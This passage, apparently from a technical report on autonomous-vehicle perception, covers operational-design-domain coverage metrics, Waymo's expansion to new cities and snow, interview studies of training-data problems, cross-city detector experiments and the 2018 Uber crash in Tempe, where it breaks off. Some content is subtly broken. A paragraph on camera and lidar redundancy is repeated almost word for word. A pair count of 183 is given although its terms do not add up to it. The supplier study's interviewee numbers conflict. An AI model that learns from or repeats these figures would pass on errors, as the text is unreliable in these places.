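A coverage measure compares the recordings with a list of conditions to show whether the team has recorded what it needs, which the number of kilometres driven doesn't show. The result depends heavily on whether the team counts the conditions one at a time or in combination.

The six features in the road sign example have 21 values between them, such as "medium fog" and "dark". The easiest target is for every value to appear somewhere in the dataset. A dataset can meet this target even if all its images of heavy rain were taken in daytime. The hardest target is for all 1,728 combinations of the six features to appear, which is rarely affordable.

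Counting pairs of values is a useful compromise. Three of the features have four values and three have three, so the number of pairs is:

(3 × 4 × 4) + (9 × 4 × 3) + (3 × 3 × 3) = 183

The same limits on glare rule out 15 of these pairs, leaving 168. This target would reveal the lack of heavy rain in the dark, but not a missing combination of three values, such as a badly damaged sign in heavy rain in the dark.

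Each image contains 15 pairs, one for every two features, so about 20 well-chosen images could include all 183 pairs if every combination were possible. Because 20 images are too few to train a detector, a coverage measure needs a minimum number of images as well as a list of pairs.

In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp propose such a measure for driving scenarios. They sort the scenarios into categories, such as another car cutting in, and add tags that describe relevant features of the ODD. For a minimum of n examples:

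coverage = [sum over all tags and categories of min(n, number of examples)] / [n × number of tags × number of categories]

Suppose n is 100 and the team has 5,000 examples of cars cutting in on dry roads and 20 on wet ones. Coverage is (100 + 20) / (100 × 2 × 1) = 60%. The formula counts only the first 100 dry examples, so the other 4,900 can't make up for the shortage of wet ones.

De Gelder and colleagues tried this on HighD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. With ten scenario categories, 18 tags and a minimum of ten examples, coverage was 100%. But the tags described only the types, positions, speeds and manoeuvres of vehicles, not weather or light, so coverage would have been 100% even if it had never rained during filming. The researchers recommend deriving the tags from the ODD, and this result shows why a team should do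 so before looking at the data.

They also measured how much of the recorded time their categories covered, and about 25% fell outside all of them. During that time, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything on the list. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead raised coverage to 100%. This second measure is a good way to find gaps in the list, although a team can also raise its score by adding a category too vague to be useful.

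Even a detailed list can leave out variety that matters. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* wanted "not just enough children, but also enough variety of children", and asked how anyone could divide up the possibilities well enough to measure this. Counting examples from different days and places measures part of that variety.

The measures so far count all conditions equally. A team can instead weight them by exposure (how often they occur) or by risk. In this example, the risk factor is the expected harm per hour of driving compared with a clear day:

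| Condition | Share of driving | Risk factor | Share of quota collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 1 | 100% |
| Clear night | 20% | 3 | 100% |
| Light rain | 8% | 4 | 50% |
| Heavy rain | 2% | 20 | 0% |

Counting the conditions equally gives a coverage of 62.5%. Weighting by exposure gives 94%, even though the team has no recordings of heavy rain. Weighting by risk, which is exposure multiplied by the risk factor, gives 72%. By this measure, the team should record heavy rain next, because it accounts for 20% of the total risk and the missing half of the light rain for only 8%. The risk factors are often little more than informed guesses, so a team should publish the unweighted figures too.

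An average miss rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of people. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) imagines a system that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, even though the system is 200 times as likely to miss a dark-skinned person. Wiesbrock therefore requires the system to meet the limit for each group separately, so each group needs enough test images of its own.

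### Adding probabilities to the ODD

Weighting by exposure requires an estimate of how often each combination occurs. Estimating all 1,728 combinations in the sign example one by one would be tedious, and few teams would keep the list up to date. Wiesbrock offers a shorter method, which he calls a probabilistically extended ontology. An engineer lists the objects and conditions in the ODD, estimates how common each value is, and describes how some values depend on others. The sign example would take 21 estimates and a description of the dependencies.

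Wiesbrock's example is a railway, where high-speed lines tend to have gentle curves and urban lines sharp ones. The engineer only has to state that one attribute increases with the other. An algorithm then calculates a Bayesian network, a model that gives a probability for every combination of attributes. The team can draw random cases from it to plan tests or recordings.

Dependencies between conditions matter as much as the individual estimates. If heavy rain occurs in 2% of the hours and night makes up 30%, heavy rain at night could make up anything from 0% to 2%. The figure of 8,300 hours calculated earlier is correct only if the two are independent. If half of the heavy rain falls at night, 5,000 hours are enough.

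The list also needs a stopping point, because an engineer can always divide "rain" more finely. Wiesbrock recommends dividing each class until the system is about equally likely to fail on any example within it. The rule is sensible, but a team can apply it only roughly before there is a system to test, so the team should expect to split some classes later.

A team can check its training data against the finished model by labelling a random sample with the model's classes and comparing each class's proportion in the sample with its proportion in the model. If detailed labelling is too expensive, the team can merge classes first. Wiesbrock wants the proportions to match. That is too strict for training data with deliberately added rare situations, but the comparison still shows how far such data depart from normal driving.

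It also helps to set the size of a test. To measure a failure rate of about p to within d, with 95% confidence, Wiesbrock's formula gives:

n ≥ (1.96 / d)² × p

Measuring a rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points therefore takes about 9,600 independent random cases.

The approach has had little practical testing. A research project used a rudimentary version for an object detector on trains, and Wiesbrock names a thorough trial on a real AI system as the next step. Some of the probabilities in the railway example were split equally for convenience. A team that borrows the method should mark such values as assumptions, as it would in the ODD.

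### How Waymo prepares for a new city

Waymo faces this planning problem whenever it extends its driverless taxi service. According to its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), in every new city the company compares its system's driving with a proven baseline, identifies local characteristics, refines the software where necessary and validates the result on roads and in simulation. Waymo reports finding fewer new characteristics with each city.

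This is also a gap analysis, but it compares how well the system drives, whereas the Darmstadt researchers compared what the recordings contain. Waymo's approach can reveal differences that nobody thought to list, but it only works once the cars are in the city.

The first cars therefore have human drivers. Waymo (2026) began driving manually in Sacramento that February to familiarize the system with the city's tree-lined avenues and busy downtown streets. For Boston, Waymo (2026) drew on a visit the year before and named cobblestones, narrow alleyways and roundabouts as features to adapt to. A team could find many of these features on a map before sending a car.

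In Denver, Waymo took about a year to go from collecting data to opening its service to the public. Chuang (2026) reported in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* that the company had been testing and collecting three-dimensional data on the city's streets since September 2025. By August 2026, it had set its own service boundary, which included most of Denver, and had been carrying employees for more than a month. Waymo (2026) had announced in July that employees would ride without a human driver before the public did. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the company began opening the service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities.

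Snow was a harder problem than the streets. In July 2025, a Waymo representative said that the company had not yet validated fully driverless operation in snow (The Denver Gazette, 2025). *Is Waymo ready for winter?* (2025) reported that snow often made up less than 5% of Waymo's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a percent.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes four steps for adding winter weather. The first is to understand what "snow" covers, from a light dusting to a whiteout, and to distinguish road surfaces such as ice, slush, tyre tracks and well-ploughed tarmac. The second is to design hardware and software that work across these conditions, including heated, self-cleaning sensors. The third is to validate the system on public roads, in simulation, and on closed courses where Waymo can make a car lose traction on ice. The fourth is to expand the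 service, with guidelines on when the cars may operate.

Waymo went to upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada for real snow, and had recorded tens of thousands of snowy miles there by October 2025. That is enough to encounter common winter conditions many times. But 30,000 miles would give only a 26% chance of encountering an event that happens once per 100,000 miles in snow, which helps explain the use of closed courses and simulation. Waymo hasn't published how many miles it wants in each condition, so outsiders can't work out its coverage.

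The local snow then didn't come. According to Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*, the city had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century after Waymo's cars arrived. Waymo replied that all its cars benefit from what any one of them learns, including in snowstorms in Minneapolis, where it had started driving in November (Waymo, 2025). Snow on a lens probably looks much the same in both cities, but recordings from Minneapolis can't show which streets Denver ploughs last or where its snowbanks block pick-up points.

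TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* noted that Denver averages about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, compared with less than five inches in Nashville, previously the coldest city with a Waymo service. Waymo didn't say whether its cars would drive in snow in Denver. It may not have needed to decide before opening, because a service can legitimately stop when snow falls. But Waymo still needs enough recorded snow to test whether the cars recognize it and stop.

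Waymo has since moved on to other cold cities. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reported the start of Waymo's fully autonomous test phase in Detroit in October. Waymo also planned to begin mapping Munich in autumn 2026 for a service in late 2027. As TNW points out, EU rules make weather limits part of the ODD that authorities approve, so Waymo will have to state whether its Munich ODD includes winter weather.

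## What goes wrong in projects that do not know the deployment environment

Waymo chooses its own cities, sends its own cars there and trains its own software. In most of the car industry, several companies share this work. Researchers have learned what goes wrong mainly by interviewing the people who do it. Most of the interviews come from a small research community in Gothenburg, Sweden, that works closely with local carmakers and suppliers.

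### Who the researchers asked

In 2022, Heyn and colleagues published a study centred on one supplier. They interviewed 13 people for about an hour each: seven from suppliers in Sweden and the United States, four from carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, one from a Japanese research company and one from the Swedish Transport Administration. They then presented the problems they had identified to four of the interviewees and published those that at least three of the four agreed with.

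*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) is based on ten interviews with people from five companies, including a carmaker and an automated-driving firm but also a telecommunications company and a maker of industrial cameras. (A runtime monitor is a program that watches a model for signs of failure while it operates.) The researchers sorted 17 challenges into six groups, including "unclear design domain". Only three interviewees raised that one, while six complained of missing requirements for variety and missing criteria for a complete dataset.

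Later in 2023, Heyn and colleagues reported on seven group interviews with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. They also held a workshop where 25 people, including five of the interviewees, voted on which topics mattered most. Participants cast 46 votes on 19 data-related topics. Data selection came first with 13% (about six votes) and data variation second with 11% (about five). Simulation, bias and future-proof datasets had about four votes each, so two people could have changed the order.

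*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* and its longer version, *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, use the same 19 interviewees. The longer version reports that 12 of them discussed ODDs, but this may overstate their interest because the interviewers had asked about the context in which a safety case is valid.

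Newer studies look further down the supply chain. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 recurring types of annotation error, based on more than 50 hours of interviews with 20 experts in Europe. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) appears to use the same interviews to examine the instructions that annotators receive. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) reports interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers about requirements that go out of date.

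These studies are not fully independent of one another. Several share authors, and the same anonymous engineers may appear in more than one. Employees of the companies concerned, including Kognic, co-wrote some of the studies. Kognic sells annotation services, so it has a commercial interest in annotation quality.

A more serious limit is that nobody measured the safety of the resulting systems or compared projects that knew the place of use with projects that didn't. The interviews show which problems experienced engineers run into and what they blame, but not how many pedestrians the systems miss as a result. Still, some of the complaints don't need a large sample to be credible, such as the complaint that an order for data in "varying weather" is too vague.

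### Orders nobody can carry out

An engineer told Heyn and colleagues about a decision to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A third pointed out that a requirement for images to contain a road doesn't specify what kind of road.

An order for training data is too vague if two very different datasets would both satisfy it. If the order only says to vary the weather, one crew could record 99 dry hours and one wet hour, while another could record 50 of each. Whoever wrote the order either didn't know where the vehicle would operate or didn't pass that information on. For the shuttle, a usable order might be "40 hours in rain of 0.5 to 2.5 mm/h, at least 15 of them after dark, on at least 12 different days and in both districts". The writer needs the town's weather records to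 choose these numbers sensibly.

A vague order also doesn't specify when to stop collecting data. Heyn and colleagues found that some companies select data by "grown habits", routines built up over the years without proper documentation. In such a project, the only target may be a number of kilometres, and collection stops when the money runs out. Without a list of conditions, the team can't measure how well its data covers them. Heyn and colleagues, who interviewed 19 people, recommend that companies agree on common metrics for variation. Until they do, a project can set its own minimum amounts of data in the order and raise them where test results are poor.

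The supplier's engineers had the same trouble with the ODD itself, because they knew of no accepted way to argue that one was complete. All 13 interviewees in that study called the lack of a standard a major obstacle. ISO has since published one, so this complaint is partly out of date, but a supplier still can't learn from a standard list of attributes which of them are present in the customer's town, such as whether it has trams.

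Teams that don't know what they need may record everything they can. Heyn and colleagues warn that datasets without a context-based specification tend to become too large for anyone to examine. They take this point from earlier research on language models, not from their interviews, but it applies to driving too. The 2,500 hours of unplanned driving in the heavy-rain example produce 90 million images per camera. At 20 seconds an image, one person would need 500,000 hours to examine them all, or about 300 years of full-time work.

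If nobody on a team can say roughly what share of its images show snow, the dataset is probably too large for the team to know what is in it. The team can estimate this by labeling a random sample of 2,000 images with the conditions in the ODD. A condition that appears in 1% of the images should show up about 20 times in the sample. If a condition doesn't show up at all, the team can be 95% confident that it appears in less than 0.15% of the images. In a dataset of 90 million, that could still be almost 135,000 images, so the next step is to search for them.

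### Assumptions that turn into facts

Engineers often have to make assumptions about the environment before anyone can confirm them. The supplier's engineers told Heyn and colleagues that documents often don't mark these assumptions, so developers can't tell them from facts. Suppose a planner expects the first customer to sell only in countries where people drive on the right, and writes "oncoming traffic is on the left". Developers then choose all their recordings to match that sentence. If the customer announces sales in Britain two years later, the developers will have no recordings of oncoming traffic on the right.

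An entry that nobody can trace to a source is a warning sign. The same interviewees reported that the person who writes a requirement often has no direct contact with the person who implements it, which is partly why such entries survive. Some assumptions are never written down. One engineer told Saeeda and colleagues that teams that annotate their own data may pass on the details in meetings, and that people easily forget them.

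The shuttle table, which records the basis for each entry, is one remedy, but it works only if someone updates it. The supplier's engineers said that changes in the environment were sometimes discovered only during development, often with no routine for deciding whether they were acceptable. Saeeda and Abraham use the term "requirements debt" for requirements that have become outdated, incomplete or contradictory. They recommend a debt register, which lists the checks a team still has to repeat after a change. If the planner's assumption about oncoming traffic fails, the register should show which recordings, labels and tests depended on it.

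### Annotators who have to guess

Hundreds of people may label one dataset, and each fills the gaps in the instructions differently. An engineer told Heyn and colleagues that annotators would label the same type of object as one class in one image and another in the next, and that this was a bigger problem than bounding boxes a few pixels out of place. Workshop participants gave consistency about five of their 31 votes on annotation, more than any other topic, and gave pixel precision none.

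The cases that are difficult to annotate often occur in ordinary traffic. An interviewee for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* asked which lane a car is in while it changes lanes, and which line counts where there are two. Saeeda and colleagues heard of uncertainty over whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Longer instructions help only up to a point, and one annotation specialist objected to 140-page guidelines.

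Annotators could resolve more of these cases themselves if they knew what the data were for. For example, an annotator who knows that a shuttle must brake for scooters in a shopping street has a reason to check whether a standing figure is on one. According to Saeeda and colleagues, annotators often don't know what the data are for. A researcher explained that carmakers' requirements may not reach suppliers directly, and are incomplete or altered by the time annotators see them.

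Simple agreement between annotators can hide the problem. Suppose two people each label the same 1,000 figures, and each calls 950 of them pedestrians and 50 scooter riders. They agree on 930, or 93%, which sounds good. But they agree on only 15 of the riders, and each has another 35 whom the other calls pedestrians. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

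κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so κ = (0.93 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Heyn and colleagues noted in 2023 that methods for testing consistency existed but companies didn't seem to use them yet.

A team can run this test on a few hundred images before it orders a million labels. The images should come from the place where the vehicle will operate, because a trial on streets without scooters would have shown excellent agreement among annotators. Where the annotators disagree, the team adds a rule and an example picture, then repeats the trial. Saeeda and colleagues also recommend recording which version of the rules each batch of labels followed, so that the team doesn't have to recheck every label when a rule changes.

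### Impossible demands and timid limits

A supplier's engineer told Heyn and colleagues that customers usually send very abstract requirements, such as that the system should "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". No test can show that a system meets this requirement. Even if a detector found all of 300,000 independently chosen pedestrians, its developers could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than one in 100,000 under similar conditions.

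The engineer responded by breaking the demand down into feasible requirements for each component. Another interviewee described using several sensors so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same person. If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians, a lidar misses 2%, and their failures are independent, they should both miss only 0.02% of them.

If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians, a lidar misses 2%, and their failures are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian 0.02% of the time. But whether the failures are independent depends on the weather. Suppose 5% of pedestrians appear in snow, where the camera misses 15% and the lidar 30%. Even if the failures are independent within the snow, both sensors miss the same 4.5% of those pedestrians, which is 0.225% of all pedestrians and more than ten times the original estimate. The overall rates of 1% and 2% can still be correct, because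 the sensors do better in clear weather. A supplier that doesn't know how often it snows therefore can't divide the detection requirement properly between the two sensors.

Two interviewees for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* said that clients sometimes send clear, well-written requirements along with data that can't meet them. For example, a client might ask for exact boxes around pedestrians who are only a few blurred pixels tall. It would help if both companies looked at sample images before agreeing on the requirements.

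Developers who don't know the deployment environment can also restrict a system too much. In the supplier study, Heyn and colleagues heard that such developers start with an ODD that is too strict, then widen it only after proving each small extension safe. This can make development needlessly long and the product overly cautious. This is the safer mistake, and a small ODD is often a sound decision. It becomes a failure when the only reason anyone can give for an exclusion is that they don't know what the environment contains.

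Suppose the shuttle's developers exclude all rain, then learn from the town's weather records that it rains during 12% of service hours but exceeds 2.5 mm/h during only 2%. Allowing rain up to 2.5 mm/h would let the shuttle run during another 10% of service hours, if tests showed that it could cope. But the crew has recorded only dry streets, so the developers must collect new data before they can find out. An interviewee in the supplier study suggested setting the limits using the hazard analysis, which estimates how often a vehicle will meet each dangerous situation. The developers could have done this before the first recording.

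### Taking labelled data to a new market

Labels are expensive, so companies want to reuse them. One interviewee asked Heyn and colleagues how to avoid starting "from scratch", and another wanted to keep using data that had cost a lot to annotate, but neither mentioned selling in another country. A head of research at a supplier described the clearest cross-market case to Saeeda and colleagues. The project's list of classes had no trams because the list came from the United States.

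One example can't show how common the problem is, but there are reasons to expect more cases. An engineering manager told Saeeda and Abraham that at first there was only Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, but that such tests now vary from country to country. Also, under the international standard on data quality, as quoted in *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), data have quality if they fulfil an organization's requirements "for a specific context".

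Much of the data stays useful in a new market, but some objects will have no label of their own. The time needed to add one depends on how the annotators originally handled those objects. Suppose a company has 500,000 images and its annotators ignored trams. Someone must now look through every image, which takes about 2,800 hours at 20 seconds each. If the annotators had instead put every unlisted vehicle in a class called "other vehicle", and 5% of the images contained one, the search would take about 140 hours.

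A company that doesn't yet know its markets can therefore protect itself with little effort by including a catch-all class. It should also keep the original recordings, with their place, date and camera settings, since labels alone can't show what the annotators left out. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) calls for shared protocols to make driving datasets easier to compare, combine and reuse. A shared list of classes could have revealed at once that trams were missing, but people or software would still have had to find the trams in the images.

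### What knowing the environment would not fix

Not knowing where the vehicle will operate may not explain all of these problems. A useful check is to ask how much of each problem would go away if the team received an accurate description of the town tomorrow.

| Failure | What the description would supply | What the team would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for "varying weather" | The conditions that occur, and how often | A way to measure them in each recording |
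| No stopping point | A list of conditions to cover | A measure of variety and minimum numbers |
| Too much data to inspect | Grounds for leaving recordings out | Sampling and search tools |
| Assumptions taken for facts | Answers to some open questions | A record of the remaining assumptions |
| Inconsistent labels | Local objects and traffic rules | Clear instructions, trials and enough time |
| "Never miss a pedestrian" | The conditions in which the demand applies | An acceptable error rate |
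| Overly narrow ODD | The amount of service each exclusion costs | Tests of what the vehicle can handle |
| Labels unfit for a new market | The classes needed there | The original recordings and money to relabel |

Supplier secrecy would still be a problem. An engineer who couldn't see inside a model told Heyn and colleagues that the supplier didn't want to reveal all the details. A carmaker in this position may know the town perfectly and still be unable to check whether the training data suit it. The researchers recommend less restrictive protection of intellectual property, but suppliers have a reason to refuse because they sell the model. A supplier could at least disclose how many images it has of each condition without handing over the images.

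Purchasing rules also cause problems. A carmaker traditionally writes a specification, sends it to several suppliers and picks the cheapest. One engineer told Heyn and colleagues that this was impossible for software trained on data, because the carmaker and supplier have to keep adjusting the work without reopening the contract each time. The engineer's company had instead chosen suppliers it could talk to. When workshop participants voted on cooperation between companies, shared tools received about ten of 46 votes and transparency received nine.

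Many labelling errors result from tight budgets. One expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues estimated that fixing such errors cost three times as much as labelling properly would have initially. Another described cutting manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. These are individual recollections, not audited costs. Describing the town where a vehicle will operate would not fund the missing checks.

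Training data can also leak into the test set. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* and found that they understood "leakage" differently depending on their job. Machine-learning engineers thought of it as a mistake in dividing the data, while design and verification engineers related it to how well the data represented real driving. A team needs to check both how the data is divided and how well it represents real driving, because a dataset can pass either check and fail the other.

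## What happens when a vehicle meets conditions its data did not contain

Researchers can measure how much a poorly matched dataset worsens a model's performance without putting anyone at risk. They train a model on recordings from one place, test it on recordings from another, and compare it with a model whose training data included the second place. Failures on public roads matter more, but they are harder to interpret because crash reports and recall notices rarely describe the training data.

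### From Singapore to Boston and back

The nuScenes dataset suits these experiments because cars with the same sensors recorded both Boston and Singapore, so a change of camera can't explain why a model does worse in the other city. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the Singapore scenes and tested them on the Boston scenes. One detected objects, one drew an overhead map of the surroundings, and one was an end-to-end driving model, a single trained network that turns camera images into a planned path. The researchers then tried to recover the lost accuracy by adding synthetic images in the style of Boston.

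| Measure in Boston | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore only | Singapore plus synthetic images | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (mean average precision) | 16.5% | 10.2% | 13.1% | 46% |
| Map from above (overlap with the true map) | 76.0% | 43.5% | 50.8% | 23% |
| Planned path (average distance from the human driver's path) | 0.87 m | 1.05 m | 0.98 m | 35% |

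The map degraded most. A plausible reason is that traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, so many of the layouts in the training data were mirror images of those in the test.

Some of the gap comes from the amount of training data rather than the place, because the models trained on both cities had 28,130 samples and the others had 12,435. Detection scores were low even with data from both cities, so the experiment is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it would be in a commercial system.

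Qian and colleagues made the synthetic images from labelled Singapore recordings, keeping the positions of the lanes and objects so that the labels remained valid. They used InternVL, a large pretrained model that handles both images and text, to describe unlabelled pictures of Boston. An image generator then used these descriptions to give the Singapore scenes Boston's buildings, plants and light. They trained the downstream models first on the synthetic images and then on the real ones from Singapore.

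The most useful result for a data team came when the researchers gave the generator descriptions of Singapore instead of Boston. Detection reached only 11.2%, a gain of 1.1 percentage points instead of 2.9. The planned path was off by 1.17 metres on average, which is worse than with no synthetic images. The same generator, with the same labelled recordings, helped much more when it had descriptions of the right city.

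*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) examines transfer in the opposite direction. The paper trains SparseDrive, another end-to-end model, on data from Boston alone and tests it in three districts of Singapore. It also tries test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting to the unlabelled images it receives in use.

| Test district | Path error | After adaptation | Collision rate | After adaptation |
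|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (reference) | 0.61 m | | 0.01% | |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The collision rate was five times as high in Holland Village as in Queenstown, although both are in Singapore. A data collection plan that listed only "Singapore" would therefore be too coarse. Adaptation removed between 8% and 46% of the excess collisions, so most of the gap remained. Some of the gap may exist because these districts are harder to drive in, since the comparison is with Boston and not with a model trained in Singapore.

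*RoCA* (2025) tested the same move between cities and reports that an added module cut SparseDrive's path error from 0.544 to 0.492 metres and its collision rate from 0.114% to 0.096%. These errors are about half as large as those in the 2026 experiment, although both studies used the same model and cities. The studies evidently differ in how they trained or scored the model, so a buyer can compare two suppliers' figures only if both used the same test.

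Developers can adapt how a vehicle drives as well as what it detects. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes adapting policies, the part of the software that chooses how to drive, from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh. The adapted policies substantially outperformed unadapted ones without using any recordings of local people driving. This could save a team a lot of collection work, but it wouldn't help a detector that had never seen a local sign.

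### What general-purpose training adds

Training on a very large collection of everyday photographs may not prepare a detector for the place where it will be used. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) trained detectors on several datasets and tested each on the others, counting only the classes that both datasets shared. A detector trained on Objects365, a large general-purpose collection, scored 0.198 on Objects365 images but only 0.020 on the street scenes of Cityscapes. Training on Cityscapes gave the best average across the datasets, 0.287.

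The researchers point to differences in how the images look, the rules annotators followed and the typical size of objects. Differences in the list of classes can't explain the drop because the test excluded them. But a score of 0.198 on familiar images is modest, and a stronger detector's score might drop less.

In the Boston experiment, synthetic images raised detection from 10.2% to 13.1% with InternVL's descriptions, but only to 10.3% without them. InternVL, a large pretrained model, therefore accounted for almost all of the improvement. But it described pictures taken in Boston, so a team would still have needed to know that its vehicle was going there.

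These research models are all less capable than the software in a commercial driverless taxi. But even Waymo rechecks its system in every new city, which it would not need to do if it could assume that the system would work as well there.

### Why a detector trained in Germany misjudged American cars

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the largest measured drops in detector performance and identifies most of the cause. The researchers trained a detector to find cars in lidar data using KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather. They then tested it on the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. Its average precision for unobstructed cars within 30 metres was 11.9%, compared with 85.3% for the same detector trained on Waymo's data.

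The detector found some of the nearly nine in ten American cars it was scored as missing. A detection counted as correct only if the predicted three-dimensional box and the true one had an overlap of at least 0.7, measured by volume. When the researchers lowered that threshold to below 0.4 in tests on the German data, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained in Germany, because they had found the cars but drawn the boxes inaccurately.

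A lidar measures only the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to use the cars in its training data to estimate where the far sides are. Germany's best-selling car at the time was the Volkswagen Golf, which is about 4 metres long, while the best-seller in the United States was the Ford F-Series, a pickup of about 5 metres. A detector trained on German streets therefore tends to draw boxes that are too small for American vehicles.

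Modest errors in each direction add up quickly. Suppose a vehicle is 5.0 metres long, 2.0 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, and the detector draws a box of 4.2 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres entirely inside the true one. The overlap is:

(4.2 / 5.0) × (1.8 / 2.0) × (1.5 / 1.8) = 0.84 × 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.63

This detection fails the test, although the box is in the right place. Seen from above, where height doesn't count, the overlap is 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.76, so the detection passes. The German detector showed the same pattern, with an average precision of 45.2% from above.

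To check this explanation, Wang and colleagues gave each detected car a box of the correct size and left its position and direction unchanged. Average precision rose from 11.9% to 77.1%. No vehicle on the road knows the true size of every car it meets, so they also tried three practical remedies:

| Remedy | What the team needs from the new place | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 11.9% |
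| Add the difference in average car size to every predicted box | Average car dimensions | 16.2% |
| Resize the cars in the German training data, then train further | Average car dimensions | 53.3% |
| Train further on ten labelled local scenes | Ten labelled scenes | 70.9% |
| Train on the full local dataset | Thousands of labelled scenes | 85.3% |

Changing the predicted boxes directly helped little because the detector already partly adjusted for larger cars, so the correction overshot. In the other direction, from Waymo's data to KITTI, the correction reduced precision from 13.1% to 3.9%. Resizing the cars in the training data worked better because it changed both the labels and the lidar points inside them, so the detector could learn how the two were related.

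A team can get the average length, width and height of cars from registration offices or sales figures before it records any data. In this experiment, using those three averages closed more than half of the gap. To look them up, the team must know which country the vehicle will operate in.

The datasets also differed in lidar equipment, weather and light, and size doesn't explain everything. Distance on the map isn't a reliable guide to how well a detector will perform either, although similarity between datasets helps. A detector trained on Waymo's data scored 74.5% on a dataset from Palo Alto, which is next to Mountain View, while one trained on the Palo Alto data scored 87.3%.

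The effect on safety depends on where the missing metre is. If the vehicle is following a pickup, the lidar measures the near end directly, so an error at the far end hardly matters. If the pickup is reversing out of a driveway, a box that is too short could leave the tailgate in space the planning software treats as free. Average precision penalizes both errors equally.

### The same street through different sensors

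New sensors can take a vehicle outside the conditions in its training data, even on the same streets. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports tests with two simulated camera setups, one of them for an SUV. When the researchers trained a detector on one setup and tested it on the other, mean average precision fell by an average of 19.6% across the detectors they tried. For BEVFormer, the most robust design, it fell by 7.2%. Because the street scenes were simulated, these figures isolate the effect of the cameras better than a comparison of two real datasets would, but they leave out the effects of real lenses, dirt and vibration.

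According to *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025), rearranging lidar sensors changes the pattern of measured points even within one region, and detectors optimized for one arrangement often do much worse with another.

### Sorting failures on the road

After a failure on a public road, the most useful question is whether the condition was inside the vehicle's ODD. If it wasn't, the vehicle should have recognized its limit and stopped, or handed over to a driver. If the condition was inside the ODD but missing from the training data, the developer needs new recordings. If it was inside the ODD and well represented in the data, more recordings may not help much, because the fault is probably in the labels, the sensors or the rest of the software.

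Companies usually publish at least an outline of the ODD, but they seldom publish how many examples of each condition their training data contained. When a vehicle mishandles a condition, outsiders often can't tell whether the data lacked examples of it or the software failed despite ample data.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's records.

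The conditions were inside the operational design domain (ODD). Uber tested on mapped routes at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), by day and night, in most weather, but not heavy rain or snow. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the car approached at about 45 mph. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The sensors also detected the woman early enough, with radar picking her up 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the history of her movement. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, when she was walking into the car's path.

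At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 74 metres away. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², increasing its braking by no more than 5 m/s³. Braking within those limits would have stopped the car in about 42 metres. But the system didn't identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because the company was worried about false alarms.

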